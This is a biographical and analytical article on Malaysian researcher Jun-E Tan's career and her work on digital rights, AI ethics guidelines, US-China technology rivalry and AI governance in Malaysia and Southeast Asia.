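# Jun-E Tan: career and work on digital rights and AI governance in Southeast Asia

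## Education, research posts and policy networks

Jun-E Tan is a Malaysian policy researcher who writes on digital rights and artificial intelligence (AI) governance in Southeast Asia. She is a Senior Research Associate at Khazanah Research Institute, a think tank in Kuala Lumpur, which she joined between December 2021 and July 2022. She came to the subject indirectly, through an engineering degree, a doctorate on how strangers learn to trust each other online, a study of Malaysian cooperatives, and commissioned work as an independent researcher.

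Digital rights are human rights applied to digital spaces, data about people, access, and a say in how technology is governed. They include protection from online harassment and a villager's claim to a usable internet connection. AI governance means the laws, standards, institutions and practices that steer how people build and use AI. Some of the pressure for it comes from civil society, meaning non-governmental groups, activists and associations outside the state and business. Much of Tan's work concerns the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN), the region's main intergovernmental organisation, which has had eleven member states since Timor-Leste joined in October 2025.

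### Education

Jun-E Tan's staff profile at Khazanah Research Institute lists a bachelor's degree in information systems engineering from Universiti Tunku Abdul Rahman in Malaysia, a master's in public policy from the University of Malaya, and a PhD in communication from Nanyang Technological University in Singapore, but gives no years. Only the doctorate has a traceable date, though not an exact one. She began the research in 2008, and the university's library dates the thesis 2012, but it was deposited in June 2013. Her abstract cites membership figures for 2013, so she must have been revising until then.

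In her thesis, *Building trust in electronic-to-face social network sites* (2013), Tan asked how people who have met only on a website decide to stay in a stranger's home or host a stranger in theirs. She studied CouchSurfing.org, which matched travellers with locals who offered a free bed. She took part in the community as an observer, interviewed members and followed their online activity.

Tan argued that CouchSurfing users build a story about the other person. A host reads a profile, looks at the site's signs of trustworthiness, and imagines how the visit would go. Checking cannot remove all doubt, so the host relies on this story to make the "leap of faith" from an online exchange to a meeting. Members also shared a story about CouchSurfers as a group, that they were trustworthy travellers with their own manners. People who could show they knew those manners seemed safer to meet.

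The site changed while Tan was studying it. Between 2008 and 2013, membership grew from about 500,000 to nearly 6 million, and the organisation that ran the site became a for-profit company. Most members took little notice at first. In Tan's account, the harm came later, from a new emphasis on events over hosting, the rush of newcomers, and technical changes to the forums and matching system that disrupted the community that had maintained the site's norms. Because these changes overlapped, their effects are hard to separate in a study of one site. Growth on that scale might have weakened the community under any owner. Tan's argument does not involve AI, but she was already examining how an operator's design decisions affect what users can safely do with one another. She returned to a similar question in 2024, when she wrote about people who work through ride-hailing and delivery apps.

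### Development research

According to published sources, Tan moved into development policy after her doctorate. Her biographies in Asia Society's *Beyond the Buzz* and DAWN's *Jun-E Tan* both list environmental and climate policy, the social and solidarity economy, and sustainable development as fields she has worked in. Neither gives an employer or date for the environmental work, which is the least documented part of her career.

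A March 2015 event programme from PROHAM, a Malaysian human rights society, lists "Dr Jun E Tan, ISIS, Malaysia" as the presenter of a case study on community economy as a response to poverty and low income (PROHAM, 2015). ISIS is the Institute of Strategic and International Studies, a Malaysian think tank. The programme gives no job title and her later biographies omit the institute, so it is not known how long she worked there or in what role.

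Tan developed the subject of the talk into a monograph for the Institute of Ethnic Studies at Universiti Kebangsaan Malaysia, *Social and Solidarity Economy for Sustainable Development in Malaysia* (2016). She uses the term "social and solidarity economy" for economic activity that considers social and environmental results as well as income, often on principles of solidarity and cooperation. She sorted the Malaysian version into cooperatives, social enterprises, civil society organisations that run economic activities, and mutual benefit societies. She wrote that a strong state shapes the direction of all four through policy, while a thriving market influences the rules they operate under.

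Tan drew part of this picture from discussions with Jaringan Ekonomi Masyarakat Malaysia, a loose network of people and organisations in the field that held regular roundtables. The rest came from visits in 2014 to four organisations, where she interviewed people in senior positions: the Malaysian branch of Tzu-Chi, a Buddhist foundation with a community recycling programme; the Credit Union Promotion Club, which educates and finances the poor; Wild Asia, an environmental consultancy; and Koperasi Belia Islam, a cooperative with an organic farming programme. Each earned income from work that also served a social and an environmental purpose. Some did so for religious reasons and others for political ones, and they shared difficulties in competing with conventional businesses for customers and labour. Tan wanted supportive policy in the short term and structural changes to the economy in the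 longer term, so that such organisations could compete on equal terms.

She said openly that she had chosen her cases by convenience, with an eye to variety, from organisations that already combined the three goals. This is a reasonable way to learn how successful ventures look to their leaders, but it doesn't show how often such ventures fail, and people in senior positions tend to speak well of their own projects. She has kept the habit of starting from practitioners. For a study of AI in Malaysia published in 2025, her institute also began by asking people in the field what worried them.

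### Independent years

By about 2020 Tan was working for herself, though no biography gives the date she started. The note accompanying *The Impact Of Artificial Intelligence On Human Rights*, her talk for Germany's Goethe-Institut, describes her as an independent researcher who takes on commissioned projects and reports. In the talk, she asked whether Southeast Asians worry more about data privacy, which tends to come first in European debates, or about exclusion and lack of access.

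Her main partner in these years was EngageMedia, a digital rights non-profit. In March 2020 EngageMedia (2020) collected a blog post, a three-part series on AI and human rights in Southeast Asia, and a closing video from an early engagement with her. Her report on AI governance in the region followed in December 2021. EngageMedia's *Digital Rights* posts from around that time include a podcast episode with Tan and an excerpt from her writing on the technology rivalry between the United States and China, which also appeared in *The Diplomat*, a foreign affairs magazine.

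EngageMedia introduced Tan as an independent researcher it had worked with. Advocacy groups have some say in which questions their researchers take up, which matters when reading the 2021 report. SHAPE-SEA, a regional academic programme on human rights and peace, had already published her study of digital rights in Southeast Asia in December 2019, so her interest in rights did not come from a single client.

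Tan explained her move from digital rights research to AI at a media conference in Sarawak in 2025. She told the audience that the problems of AI are "a continuation and escalation" of earlier ones over digital rights and internet freedom, according to Sarawak Tribune's *Understanding AI’s impact on our rights, daily lives*.

An entry from the same period, titled *Jun-E Tan*, appears under "fellowships and awards" in the history and philosophy of science section of a University of Cambridge website. It is a short biography that lists the December 2019 study as her newest paper, which puts it in 2020 or 2021. It does not mention a specific fellowship or award, a term, a sum of money or a project. She therefore had some recognised connection with the Cambridge group, but calling her a "Cambridge fellow" would be a guess.

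### Khazanah Research Institute

Tan appears to have moved to her present post, Senior Research Associate at Khazanah Research Institute, between about December 2021 and July 2022. New Mandala, a website on Southeast Asian affairs, described her as an independent policy researcher in Kuala Lumpur when the EngageMedia report was her latest work, so in December 2021 or soon after. She held the Khazanah post when she moderated a panel at which Asia Society launched a report on data and AI in five Southeast Asian countries. The speakers' photographs on the event page have file dates of July 2022. Biographies often lag behind a change of job, so she may have moved early in that period.

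The institute studies Malaysian economic and social policy, including housing, food, health, wages, public finance and digital technology. Its sponsor is Khazanah Nasional, the Malaysian federal government's sovereign wealth fund, so Tan writes about the state's handling of AI from a body with state-linked funding. It is difficult to judge from outside how much this influences the work, but the institute has still made demands of the government. In September 2024, it called for a central national AI agency and for rules that could adapt as the country adopts the technology.

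Tan was writing articles for the institute by the spring of 2023. That April, she and her colleague Rachel Gong argued in *Digital Governance* (Gong and Tan, 2023) that large technology corporations have too much influence over digital adoption and data collection in much of the world, including Malaysia, and that technologies that cross borders need a global framework. The United Nations was then preparing its Global Digital Compact, an agreement on shared principles for the digital world.

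That article belongs to "Views", a series of commentaries that Khazanah Research Institute publishes to encourage discussion. The institute says they "do not represent KRI's official views". The series also includes Tan's three articles from October and November 2025 on "AI slop", low-quality material produced in bulk with AI. Her longer studies appeared outside the series, as a discussion paper on platform workers in August 2024 and a full report on AI governance in Malaysia in January 2025.

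### Policy networks

Tan's name also appears on the websites of several international organisations, though this does not necessarily mean she holds a post in them. DAWN, a network of feminist scholars and activists from the Global South, has an author page for her. It describes her there as a policy researcher in a Malaysian think tank and mentions no post within the network.

The Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank in Washington, also has a profile page for her, *Jun-E Tan*, which gives her job at the institute and her research interests but no role at Carnegie. Carnegie runs a Digital Democracy Network of researchers and activists from many countries. Tan works on the same topics but was not a member in December 2025. Carnegie Endowment's *Digital Democracy Network Members* for that month has thirteen names, including two specialists on Southeast Asia, Irene Poetranto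 and Janjira Sombatpoonsiri, but not hers. She also did not write for the network's 2025 essay collection, *Digital Democracy in a Divided Global Landscape* (Feldstein, Basu and colleagues, 2025). She may have been a member earlier, since the list covers only one month.

Her involvement with AI Safety Asia, a non-profit founded in 2024, is much better documented. Between September 2024 and March 2025, it held six roundtables on how Southeast Asian countries deal with the risks of AI, inviting 29 panellists in all. The discussions centred on how governments should weigh existential risk, the chance that AI threatens humanity as a whole, against a wider range of risks such as disinformation and lost jobs. Tan spoke at the January 2025 session on Malaysia and Thailand with four others: a policy officer from the European Commission's AI Office, a researcher from the Institute for AI Policy and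 Strategy, a technology lawyer, and a director of the ASEAN Youth Organization. The organisers wanted at least one expert, local where possible, to represent each country. Tan was the only one of the five from a Malaysian institution, so she presumably represented Malaysia.

The results went into *AI Safety Governance, the Southeast Asian Way* (Chua, Tham and Okolo, 2025), a report that AI Safety Asia wrote with the Brookings Institution, an American think tank. The report uses "AI safety" broadly, for the management of risks associated with AI. The authors based the country profiles on points from the roundtables and their own additional research, then sent each profile back to the speakers for review. Tan therefore contributed to the Malaysian profile both as a speaker and as a reader of the draft. The roundtables did not directly cover the recommendations, which the authors present as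 their own analysis, not necessarily shared by the speakers.

Chua and colleagues thank Tan as a contributor. Their list of contributors also includes Brookings communications staff and a research intern, so the term covers anything from appearing on a panel to working on the website. The appendix lists five of the speakers as advisers to AI Safety Asia, and Tan is not one of them.

None of these organisations has announced a newer post or an advisory role for her in 2026. Her Khazanah Research Institute profile still lists her as a Senior Research Associate, the title she already held in mid-2022. The latest publication on the profile is the last of the "AI slop" articles, from 10 November 2025.

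## Digital rights research and first writing on AI, 2019 to 2022

Tan's work on AI grew out of her research into what activists in Southeast Asia meant by "digital rights". They used the phrase all the time, but she could find only one full definition in the academic literature, and its author considered it unfinished. Researchers who needed to measure digital rights tended to include only free expression and privacy. In July 2019 she went to Manila, Kuala Lumpur and Bangkok to ask advocates what they thought the term covered.

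### Four spheres of digital rights

Tan's chapter "Digital Rights in Southeast Asia" appeared in Khoo and Simandjuntak's *Exploring the Nexus between Technologies and Human Rights* (2019). It draws on five focus groups and one interview, with 24 respondents in all. Two groups met in Manila, one of Filipinos and one of people who worked across the region. Two more met in Kuala Lumpur and one in Bangkok, where Tan also held the interview. Sessions lasted about three hours. Participants wrote what digital rights meant to them on sticky notes, sorted the notes by theme and discussed them. They then talked about their own work and the obstacles to it.

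Tan noticed that people meant two things by "digital". Some meant a space where people speak and gather. Others meant data that represents a person, which need not be online. A face scanner on an office door, for example, is digital even if it isn't connected to the internet. Tan based one sphere of rights on each meaning. She took two more from development work, where people ask who gets a technology and who decides how it develops.

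"Conventional rights in digital spaces" are existing human rights, such as free expression and freedom from violence, applied to places like social media. Participants in Malaysia described a woman who went to the police after receiving death and rape threats online. The police first advised her to log off. When she pursued the case, they told her to go through thousands of hateful comments herself and pick out the worst.

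"Data-centred rights", chiefly privacy and security, protect people by protecting the data about them. Filipino participants worried about a national identity system that would record where people used their cards and link those records to one number. Tan cited two scholars, Hintz and Milan, on how companies and governments turn citizens into "data doubles" and sort them accordingly, which affects what they can get. She returned to the idea in a 2023 article on digital doubles.

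"Access to the digital" depends on having an internet connection and being able to use digital services and content. Malaysian banks were replacing tellers with cash machines that blind customers could not operate. In the Philippines, people on Free Basics, a free Facebook service that gave access to only certain websites, could read headlines in their feed but had to pay to open the articles. Participants thought this rewarded misleading headlines.

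"Governance of the digital" is about having a say in how companies and states run all this. Participants spoke mostly about not having one. One said users could not influence a foreign platform "short of boycotting the product". Everyone agreed that ASEAN was a poor place to press the issue, because under its principle of non-interference complaints go back to the national level.

Tan's table lists one right in the governance sphere and six under conventional rights. Participation looks more like a means of securing the other rights than a group of its own. The categories also overlap, as she acknowledged. One Filipino participant could not apply for a passport without also signing up for the national identity card, which is a problem of both access and data. The scheme works better as a checklist of what campaigns overlook than as a classification.

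The research found that most advocacy was about conventional rights, partly because governments kept passing laws that restricted online speech, and media freedom groups already knew how to fight such laws. A Thai petition against changes to the Computer-related Crime Act gathered more than 300,000 signatures, though many such campaigns raised awareness without changing policy. Few advocates had technical training, and groups usually could not defend themselves when attackers flooded their websites with traffic or intercepted their data through fake phone towers. Advocates also found AI difficult and seldom discussed it. They wanted organisations to hire their own technical staff, and cited Taiwan, where activist programmers had joined the movement.

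Tan chose her three countries because they were active and most of her contacts were there. One respondent named the Philippines, Indonesia and Myanmar as the most active countries, and two of those had no national focus group. Her brief descriptions of the movements in places such as Vietnam and Brunei, which also had no group, rest on the impressions of outsiders. All the groups met in large, well-connected cities. Tan thought this might explain why they said little about basic internet access, at a time when about 40% of the region's people were still offline.

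### From digital rights to AI

Tan took these questions to Coconet II, a week-long camp for digital rights activists in October 2019. In EngageMedia's *What are digital rights?* (2020), Kathleen Azali, who managed the organisation's digital rights programme, recalled asking the camp's 120 participants how they defined digital rights. Most gave some version of "human rights online". One included environmental sustainability, which does not clearly fit any of Tan's four spheres. Azali recommended Tan's framework but said it was not the only valid one.

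The camp held a series of sessions on AI, which Tan described in EngageMedia's *Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights*. In one, participants handed out sweets under skewed rules to see how biased data and biased program logic can make each other worse. They then tried to write fairer rules and found it hard. Tan co-hosted a session called "Big Brother is Not The Only Narrative", about two novels. In George Orwell's *1984*, the state watches people to rule them by fear, until they censor themselves and even their thoughts. In Franz Kafka's *The Trial*, a man is accused of a crime he knows nothing about, based on records he cannot find. He has no way to challenge the officials, who have no interest in his thoughts or anything else about him beyond his papers.

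Tan thought Kafka's story of a defendant might be closer than Big Brother to how governments and companies were using AI. Campaigners who fear Big Brother ask for an end to surveillance, while those who have Kafka's story in mind ask that people be able to see their files, learn the reasons for decisions and appeal to somebody who can change them. The story is also a reply to people who say they have nothing to hide, because the defendant doesn't appear to be hiding anything.

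Over the next five months she wrote three introductory articles on AI for civil society groups. In EngageMedia's *Human Rights Concerns on Artificial Intelligence in Southeast Asia* (2019), she began with machine learning, in which a computer derives its own rules from data. She wrote that harm could come from poor data, the designers' values, or a system's unpredictable interaction with its surroundings. She also cited a warning from Arvind Narayanan, a Princeton computer scientist, that although AI had done well at perception, such as recognising faces, its use to predict social outcomes, such as crime or job performance, was "fundamentally dubious". None of the 32 sets of AI principles in a chart she consulted came from Southeast Asia.

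In the same article, Tan argues that being left out of datasets can matter more in parts of Asia than the misuse of data. A system trained on American and British data, for example, may work badly for Malaysians. She took the point from a session at the 2017 Internet Governance Forum, a United Nations meeting, where the examples were India and Malaysia. That is thin support for a claim about Southeast Asia. Her own Malaysian participants had recently complained of the opposite problem, a plan to add mobile phone numbers to national identity records, which would make it easier to profile people. The two concerns also conflict, because the obvious way to reduce exclusion is to collect more data.

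Tan dealt with that tension more directly in EngageMedia's *Can't live with it, can't live without it?* in February 2020. She weighed the risks of not using AI for development against the risks of using it badly. A lender that looks beyond credit history can help poor people who have never borrowed much, but it can also mark people down for something arbitrary. She mentioned a system that gave lower scores to applicants who typed in capital letters. Ruangguru, an Indonesian tutoring company, was using AI to tailor lessons for 15 million students, most of them outside the cities. In India, however, the switch from paper to digital welfare records had cut off people who were entitled to help, and some had starved.

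Tan used the Indian case to support her broader point that technology can distract from the real problem. Officials there tried to remove duplicate and fake cards, but the waste came mainly from corruption and poor management higher up. She reported no comparable disaster in Southeast Asia, where she thought the technology was still too new. Governments' ability to use it varied widely, with Singapore ranked first in the world and Timor-Leste 173rd in an index of readiness for AI in public services.

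In the last article, which EngageMedia (2020) published in March, she separated these failures from deliberate abuse. She described her earlier concerns as "AI safety and unintended consequences", using "AI safety" in the narrow sense of systems going wrong unintentionally. She then turned to AI as a weapon against civil and political rights. The two problems need different remedies. Better data and testing might fix a welfare system that rejects the wrong people, but they would make a system for tracking dissidents more effective.

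She identified three threats: government surveillance, tailored messages aimed at narrow groups of voters, and AI-generated disinformation. Her evidence was strongest on surveillance. A 2019 index covered seven Southeast Asian countries, most of which used at least two of the three technologies it counted: smart-city systems, facial recognition and smart policing. All seven used Chinese technology. Tan noted that the index did not separate lawful from unlawful uses, so it showed more about which technologies governments had than about how they used them.

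She described how the consultancy Cambridge Analytica had built psychological profiles from Facebook data to target voters. Her Philippine example was much cruder. Local campaigns in 2019 had paid Facebook to promote posts in particular places, and some of those posts attacked opponents. She expected fake video to become indistinguishable from real footage, and cheap enough for any novice to make, within months, but it took years. She had already found a Malaysian politician who dismissed a sex video as a politically motivated deepfake, a kind of denial that is hard to check once people know that such fakes exist.

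### Against relying on AI ethics guidelines

By August 2020, companies, governments and universities had produced at least 84 sets of ethical principles for AI, none of them legally binding. In EngageMedia's *A critical view of AI ethics*, Tan wrote that the more she read, the less she believed the principles would limit harm without substantial help from regulation or technical standards.

Part of her case was about the guidelines' content, for which she relied on published reviews. These found that the guidelines clustered around transparency, fairness, avoiding harm, responsibility and privacy. Thilo Hagendorff, who reviewed 22 of them, argued that the most common principles were the ones engineers could most easily turn into mathematics. Very few guidelines addressed political abuse of AI, democratic control or environmental costs. Another group of researchers examined seven public statements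 and found that all the discussion was about how to build AI well, and that not building a system was never considered an option. Only one document in the collection of 84 came from Southeast Asia, a discussion paper from Singapore's data protection commission.

The other part was about practice. In EngageMedia's *Problems in putting principles into practice*, Tan described five abuses that the philosopher Luciano Floridi had named. A company can shop among guidelines for one that fits what it already does, make a show of ethics, or use its principles to argue against legislation. It can also move research that would be unacceptable at home to another country, which Floridi called "ethics dumping", or make less effort to act ethically where it expects a lower return from doing so, which he called "ethics shirking".

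Tan thought dumping and shirking were the practices Southeast Asians should worry about. She said she had no example of dumping, but could imagine a company training facial recognition in Malaysia, where data protection was weak. Her example of shirking was the poor pay and conditions of content moderators in the Philippines who worked as contractors for Facebook and YouTube. She added that the same thing was happening in the United States. This weakens the example somewhat, because shirking means behaving worse where standards are lower.

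She had better evidence that guidelines have little influence on the people who build software. One survey of 63 software engineering students and 105 developers found that a professional association's code of ethics had an effect of "almost zero". In a study of 21 AI practitioners in Australia, most could not recall specific wording from their companies' codes, though they said they followed them. They did pay attention to the law and to what their employers and clients wanted. This fits Tan's conclusion that regulation would do more, although neither study directly compared guidelines with regulation.

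Defenders of voluntary principles accepted much of this. A commentator for RSIS (2019), a school of international studies in Singapore, conceded that countries interpret the principles very differently but valued them as a shared language for similar problems. In *Putting AI Ethics into Practice* (2020), the Asian think tank LIRNEasia saw some merit in complaints about abstraction and "ethics washing", but still thought that ethics helped people say which values AI should embody. *The Role and Limits of Principles in AI Ethics* argues that agreement on principles is important but only a starting point. Stix (2021), then coordinator of the European Commission's expert group on AI, responded to the criticism that nobody implements such principles by looking for ways to make them usable in policy.

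The disagreement is mostly about timing and motive. The defenders are right to want principles early if these prepare the ground for law, but early principles do damage if companies use them to delay it. Tan cited Rodrigo Ochigame, a former MIT researcher, for the second view. He argued that technology companies had sponsored the ethics debate to avoid strict rules. His argument is evidence of what some companies wanted, but it does not establish whether countries with guidelines legislated later than they otherwise would have.

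In the last article of the series, EngageMedia's *Alternative ethical frameworks for AI*, Tan conceded, following Floridi, that self-regulation is useful where no law exists or where a law needs ethical interpretation. For example, a platform can improve conditions for its gig workers before anyone forces it to. She then looked for ethical ideas outside the Western tradition. Under ubuntu, an African philosophy in which people become persons through their relations with others, a decision system could be accurate and transparent and still be wrong if it left marginalised people out of its design. She also drew on Confucian thought, which treats ethics as a continuing effort to balance obligations, with no final list of rules. She ended by asking, without answering, what Southeast Asia's own indigenous traditions might contribute. These ideas could broaden the content of ethical guidelines,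 but they don't make guidelines any harder for companies to ignore.

### The 2021 report on AI governance

Tan's next large project focused on civil society. The main question of her December 2021 report, as introduced in EngageMedia's *AI Governance in Southeast Asia*, was how civil society can take part in AI governance, or intervene in other ways, "to safeguard AI safety and security". EngageMedia used the phrase broadly to mean protecting people against the potential harms of AI. Tan interviewed AI experts and academics in governance, human rights and technology, and drew on the interviews to make recommendations on policy and advocacy.

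EngageMedia, which published the report, explained the findings to a wider audience in a 2022 Jakarta Post article, *Rules for AI use needed in Southeast Asia's smart cities*. The article listed a digital divide, low digital literacy, inadequate laws on AI, and institutions too weak to enforce them. Tan had also stressed that governments were unequally prepared to use AI for public services, and that surveillance was a risk in a region where authoritarian rule was spreading. Events in Singapore during the pandemic gave some support to her warning about surveillance. The government admitted in early 2021 that police could use contact-tracing data in criminal investigations, and after a public backlash it limited this to serious crimes.

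Tan wanted policymakers to start by asking whether a technology's intended users needed or wanted it. Civil society groups could help answer that, since they could identify both the risks of AI and the social problems it might ease. In a podcast about the report, EngageMedia passed on her advice that these groups join larger networks to deal with policymakers and collect people's lived experiences of AI. In *Why AI alone cannot 'cure' societal problems*, Tan also encouraged them to get involved when governments buy AI systems. A participant in her Thai focus group had said in 2019 that vendors drove much of the state's buying of data systems, with no immediate use for the data in mind.

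However, she was now giving civil society a watchdog's role in a technical field, two years after her own research found that it lacked technical skills. She did call for building the capacity of both civil society and the state. Until that happened, groups could more easily question why a city wanted facial recognition than test whether the system worked.

### Between the United States and China

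Tan also used the interviews in two articles on the technology rivalry between the United States and China, Southeast Asia's main suppliers of AI. She began with the case against China in EngageMedia's *Geopolitics of AI*. Through its Digital Silk Road, China was selling packages of networks, data centres and smart-city systems that could tie customers to technology shaped by the Chinese state. Critics feared espionage and the export of authoritarian practices.

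She then asked whether the United States was a safer choice, and was not convinced. Edward Snowden's leaks in 2013 had exposed vast American surveillance, including the routine collection of emails and photos from large technology companies. Those companies also had their own reasons to watch people, since they made money by predicting and shaping behaviour. After the violence that followed the 2020 presidential election, Tan thought it was increasingly hard to present the rivalry as democracy against digital authoritarianism. Her comparison is fair on spying, but she says less about the courts, journalists and legislators who can challenge surveillance much more freely in the United States than in China.

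In EngageMedia's *What does the US-China AI rivalry mean for Southeast Asia?*, she turned to what the region could do. Her interviewees did not favour the term "digital colonisation", which some scholars used to describe foreign powers extracting the region's data as they once extracted raw materials. They said data protection law in the region was weak or missing, so local companies would exploit people's data even if the foreigners left. They considered good domestic regulation more important than the supplier's nationality. One also opposed forcing companies to keep data inside a country, because more local control is not necessarily better.

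Tan noted in a footnote that the experts she interviewed took "colonisation" to mean one country imposing on another, whereas the scholars she cited were concerned with vulnerable populations wherever they lived. The experts had therefore rejected a narrower idea than the one in the literature. Their practical advice still applies, since a good data protection law would restrain both foreign and local companies.

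She also thought Southeast Asian governments had more choice than the talk of colonisation implied. They could weigh price, function and strategy, and in the short term the rivalry might get them better terms from both sides. In the longer term, she expected separate Chinese and American standards to weaken international cooperation, which would hurt small countries most. The Diplomat published the argument for foreign-policy readers in February 2022 as *What Does the US-China AI Rivalry Mean For Southeast Asia?*, and New Mandala published a shorter version, *What does the US-China AI rivalry mean for Southeast Asia?*.

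Tan's account of missing rules is now dated, since Fong, in *What is Shaping Artificial Intelligence (AI) Governance Policies in Southeast Asia?*, credits the region's governments with significant recent efforts to set guardrails for AI. The dependence Tan described has lasted longer. *AI Governance in the Indo-Pacific* (Nachiappan, 2026) still describes the United States and China as dominating AI development while Southeast Asian states work out their own approaches. Both powers now want the region's states as members of their AI blocs as well as customers. According to NTU's *China and US push Southeast Asia over their AI blocs* (2026), the United States wants the region in Pax Silica, its planned AI supply chain without China, and China wants its neighbours in a new World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organisation. The leverage Tan described depends on being able to deal with both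 sides, which would be harder for a government that had joined one of them.

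## Research on how Malaysia should govern AI, 2023 to 2026

After joining Khazanah Research Institute, Tan wrote more about Malaysia and less about the region as a whole. She began with data-centred rights, which few of the groups in her 2019 study had worked on.

### Protecting digital doubles

In *Addressing Data-centred Rights* (2023), Tan returned to the idea of "data doubles" from her 2019 chapter, now calling them "digital doubles". These data portraits of people were becoming more complete because of online activity, medical files, bank records and body measurements.

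She gave two examples from Malaysian public services. The Penang state government was using facial recognition on its security cameras to fight crime. Courts in Sabah and Sarawak, the Malaysian states on Borneo, were piloting statistical software to help judges sentence people for drug and rape offences, and planned to move to machine learning. Tan found little reporting on whether either system was safe or effective. She was concerned because similar tools had amplified racial bias in the United States. That is a good reason to test the Malaysian systems, but it doesn't show that they are biased, since they use different data on a different population.

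Tan described two ways to protect people. The first is to govern the data, through an organisation's rules for keeping it private and secure. She wanted these rules to cover metadata and non-personal data too, because people can draw inferences from them. The second is to govern the applications that use the data. The sentencing pilot shows why the first may not be enough, because even if a court kept its case records perfectly secure, software that relied on them could still recommend unfair sentences.

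Tan looked to the European Union's draft AI Act of 2021 for rules on AI applications, which it sorted by risk. The draft would ban some uses, such as social scoring by public authorities, closely regulate others, such as recruitment software, and leave most, such as spam filters, largely alone. She warned that "the devil is in the details", but welcomed the draft as a move away from industry self-regulation and from the ethics guidelines she had criticised in 2020. She wanted Malaysia to have its own regulatory structures in place as it carried out its AI plans.

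Her Khazanah Research Institute profile also lists a May 2024 report on digital health records under Rachel Gong's name and a December 2024 article on the cybersecurity risks of AI under Laventhen Sivashanmugam's. The list shows only one name for each work, even for the January 2025 report, which has four authors. Tan was therefore probably a co-author of both works, with Gong and Sivashanmugam as the lead authors. Her contribution to each is unclear.

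### The August 2024 roundtable

In 2024 Khazanah Research Institute began a study of AI's impact and governance in Malaysia. Its researchers interviewed more than 20 people in the field. On 27 August they presented preliminary findings in Kuala Lumpur to a roundtable of policymakers, officials, companies, academics, civil society groups and independent experts.

Tan reported the discussion in *Navigating Malaysia's AI Future* (2024). When the organisers polled the room, 25 of 31 people chose standards over laws as the main basis for AI governance, and 23 of 30 chose separate rules for sectors such as finance and health over general rules like the European Union's. Tan called the result a "quick temperature check" and acknowledged that the sample was not representative and that the choices were not really either-or. She did not break the votes down by employer, so it is impossible to tell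 how many came from companies that would have to obey such laws.

Participants agreed more about coordination. They said government agencies were running many AI projects in isolation and duplicating one another's work. They broadly supported the institute's proposal for a central national AI agency but disagreed over whether it should oversee regulation. Tan suggested other functions for it, such as carrying out the national AI strategy, connecting experts, and telling the public about AI's effects.

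The institute made the proposal public on 2 September. In its statement, published in The Sun, it also called for adaptable rules and said Malaysia should learn from other countries' rules without copying them wholesale, because it is mainly a deployer of AI.

The Cabinet approved a National AI Office on 28 August, according to w.media's *Malaysia's National AI Office to be empowered on July 28* (2026). That was one day after the roundtable and five days before the statement, so the government must already have been planning the office, and the institute should not be credited with it. Said and Nabilah (2024), writing for the think tank ISIS Malaysia, also thought AI governance might require "a captain to steer the ship".

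### The January 2025 report

Tan published the full study, *AI Governance in Malaysia* (2025), as first author with Gong, Khoo Wei Yang and Nik Syafiah Anis Nik Sharifulden. They used the interviews and the roundtable to work out which risks concerned people in Malaysian AI policy, what made those risks hard to govern, and what the country could do.

Their framework separates risk from readiness. Some of the problems people raised, such as low public awareness of privacy rights, make AI's dangers worse but are not dangers of AI itself. *Clarity on AI's impact crucial for governance framework* (2025), extracts published in The Edge Malaysia, says that separating the two allows more targeted measures. For example, a government can train its officials without first settling how dangerous AI will become.

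The report identifies three main types of risk for Malaysia. The first is being left behind. If companies and public bodies are slow to adopt AI, people miss out on its benefits, traditional firms lose customers to newer competitors, and the country loses export markets.

The second is unsafe AI and unintended consequences. Some of these are accidents, in which a system fails technically, or poor design and data make it biased, unreliable or insecure. Others are structural, and can happen even if every system works as intended. In a letter to Malaysiakini, Gong and Khoo gave the example of firms automating routine work. Each firm saves money, but if enough firms do it, unemployment may rise or wages may fall, which could cause unrest in the long term.

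The third is malicious use, which includes crimes such as fraud and cyberattacks, as well as acts that may be legal but are ethically questionable, such as spreading disinformation. The authors were most concerned that AI makes such harm easy to cause, even for people who could not have managed it before.

The line between risk and readiness is not always clear. In their letter, Gong and Khoo cited American lawyers who submitted court cases invented by ChatGPT as an example of unintended harm, but the lawyers could also be an example of users who were not ready for the technology. The decision to treat slow adoption as an AI risk matters more, because it puts lost sales in the same framework as a fatal crash and makes any new rule look like a trade of one risk for another.

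The report finds gaps in four areas of readiness:

- **Governance:** Malaysia had a National Data Sharing Policy, but its governance structures still discouraged public bodies and companies from sharing information.
- **Capabilities:** The national training system needed to prepare workers to use AI alongside their own skills. Labour policy and industrial policy also had to support each other, or people would train for jobs that did not exist.
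- **Education:** Most small businesses were probably unaware of the rules that applied to their AI products, and members of the public who did not know their rights were easier to exploit.
- **Resources:** Progress in the other three areas would take money.

The paper also described five challenges for the state, which The Sun summarised. Agencies did not coordinate. Government lacked both skilled staff and frameworks that brought technical, legal and ethical questions together. AI's complexity made it hard to regulate by traditional means, and officials found it hard to turn policy into enforceable law. The state had to protect people without stifling innovation. Finally, much of the AI supply chain was outside Malaysia's control.

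Tan and colleagues made six recommendations. They put national coordination first, to support the other five, and warned that it would take years to produce results. They wanted Malaysia to decide its position in global debates on AI and to help write international rules. At home, they recommended a flexible regulatory framework that used many tools besides legislation, and stronger data governance, including common principles for sharing data so that developers could build technology suited to local conditions.

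The last two recommendations concern knowledge. The first is that experts from different disciplines and places work together, and that ordinary people take part in discussions of AI and be taught how to use it. The second is independent oversight of AI's effects, including the collection of data on harms and on high-risk uses of AI by the government and large corporations, so that the public can hold both to account. Separate tracking of how small firms adopt AI would help industrial policy.

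Interviews were a sensible start, but they show what worried the people interviewed, not how often each harm occurs. Tan made a similar point at the Sarawak Media Conference in 2025. According to Sarawak Tribune, she said research and oversight were the area "most lacking", because Malaysia had no system for reporting harm from AI. She said many of the risks people discussed were speculative, while real incidents went unrecorded. She wanted a local record of incidents to guide policy, and a registry of AI providers that could serve small businesses.

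She also updated her four spheres of digital rights for that audience. Online safety now included scams and sexual deepfakes, and concerns about access included the division of digital spaces along geopolitical lines. She thought teaching people to use AI was no longer enough, and that they should also learn how it affected them as consumers and citizens.

### The case for light rules

Tan and Nik Sharifulden dealt with regulation more fully in *Finding the Right Balance* (March 2025). They argued that too much regulation could leave Malaysia behind, while too little would expose it to accidents and misuse. They recommended "a softer approach at the current time", possibly followed by tighter rules and laws. Most of the people they consulted wanted the same.

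This is less of a departure from Tan's 2023 support for risk-based law than it seems, because standards set by a government are not industry self-regulation, and she had already backed technical standards alongside regulation in 2020. But in 2025 she was willing to let the stricter regulatory structures come later, whereas in 2023 she had wanted regulatory structures in place as the country moved ahead with AI.

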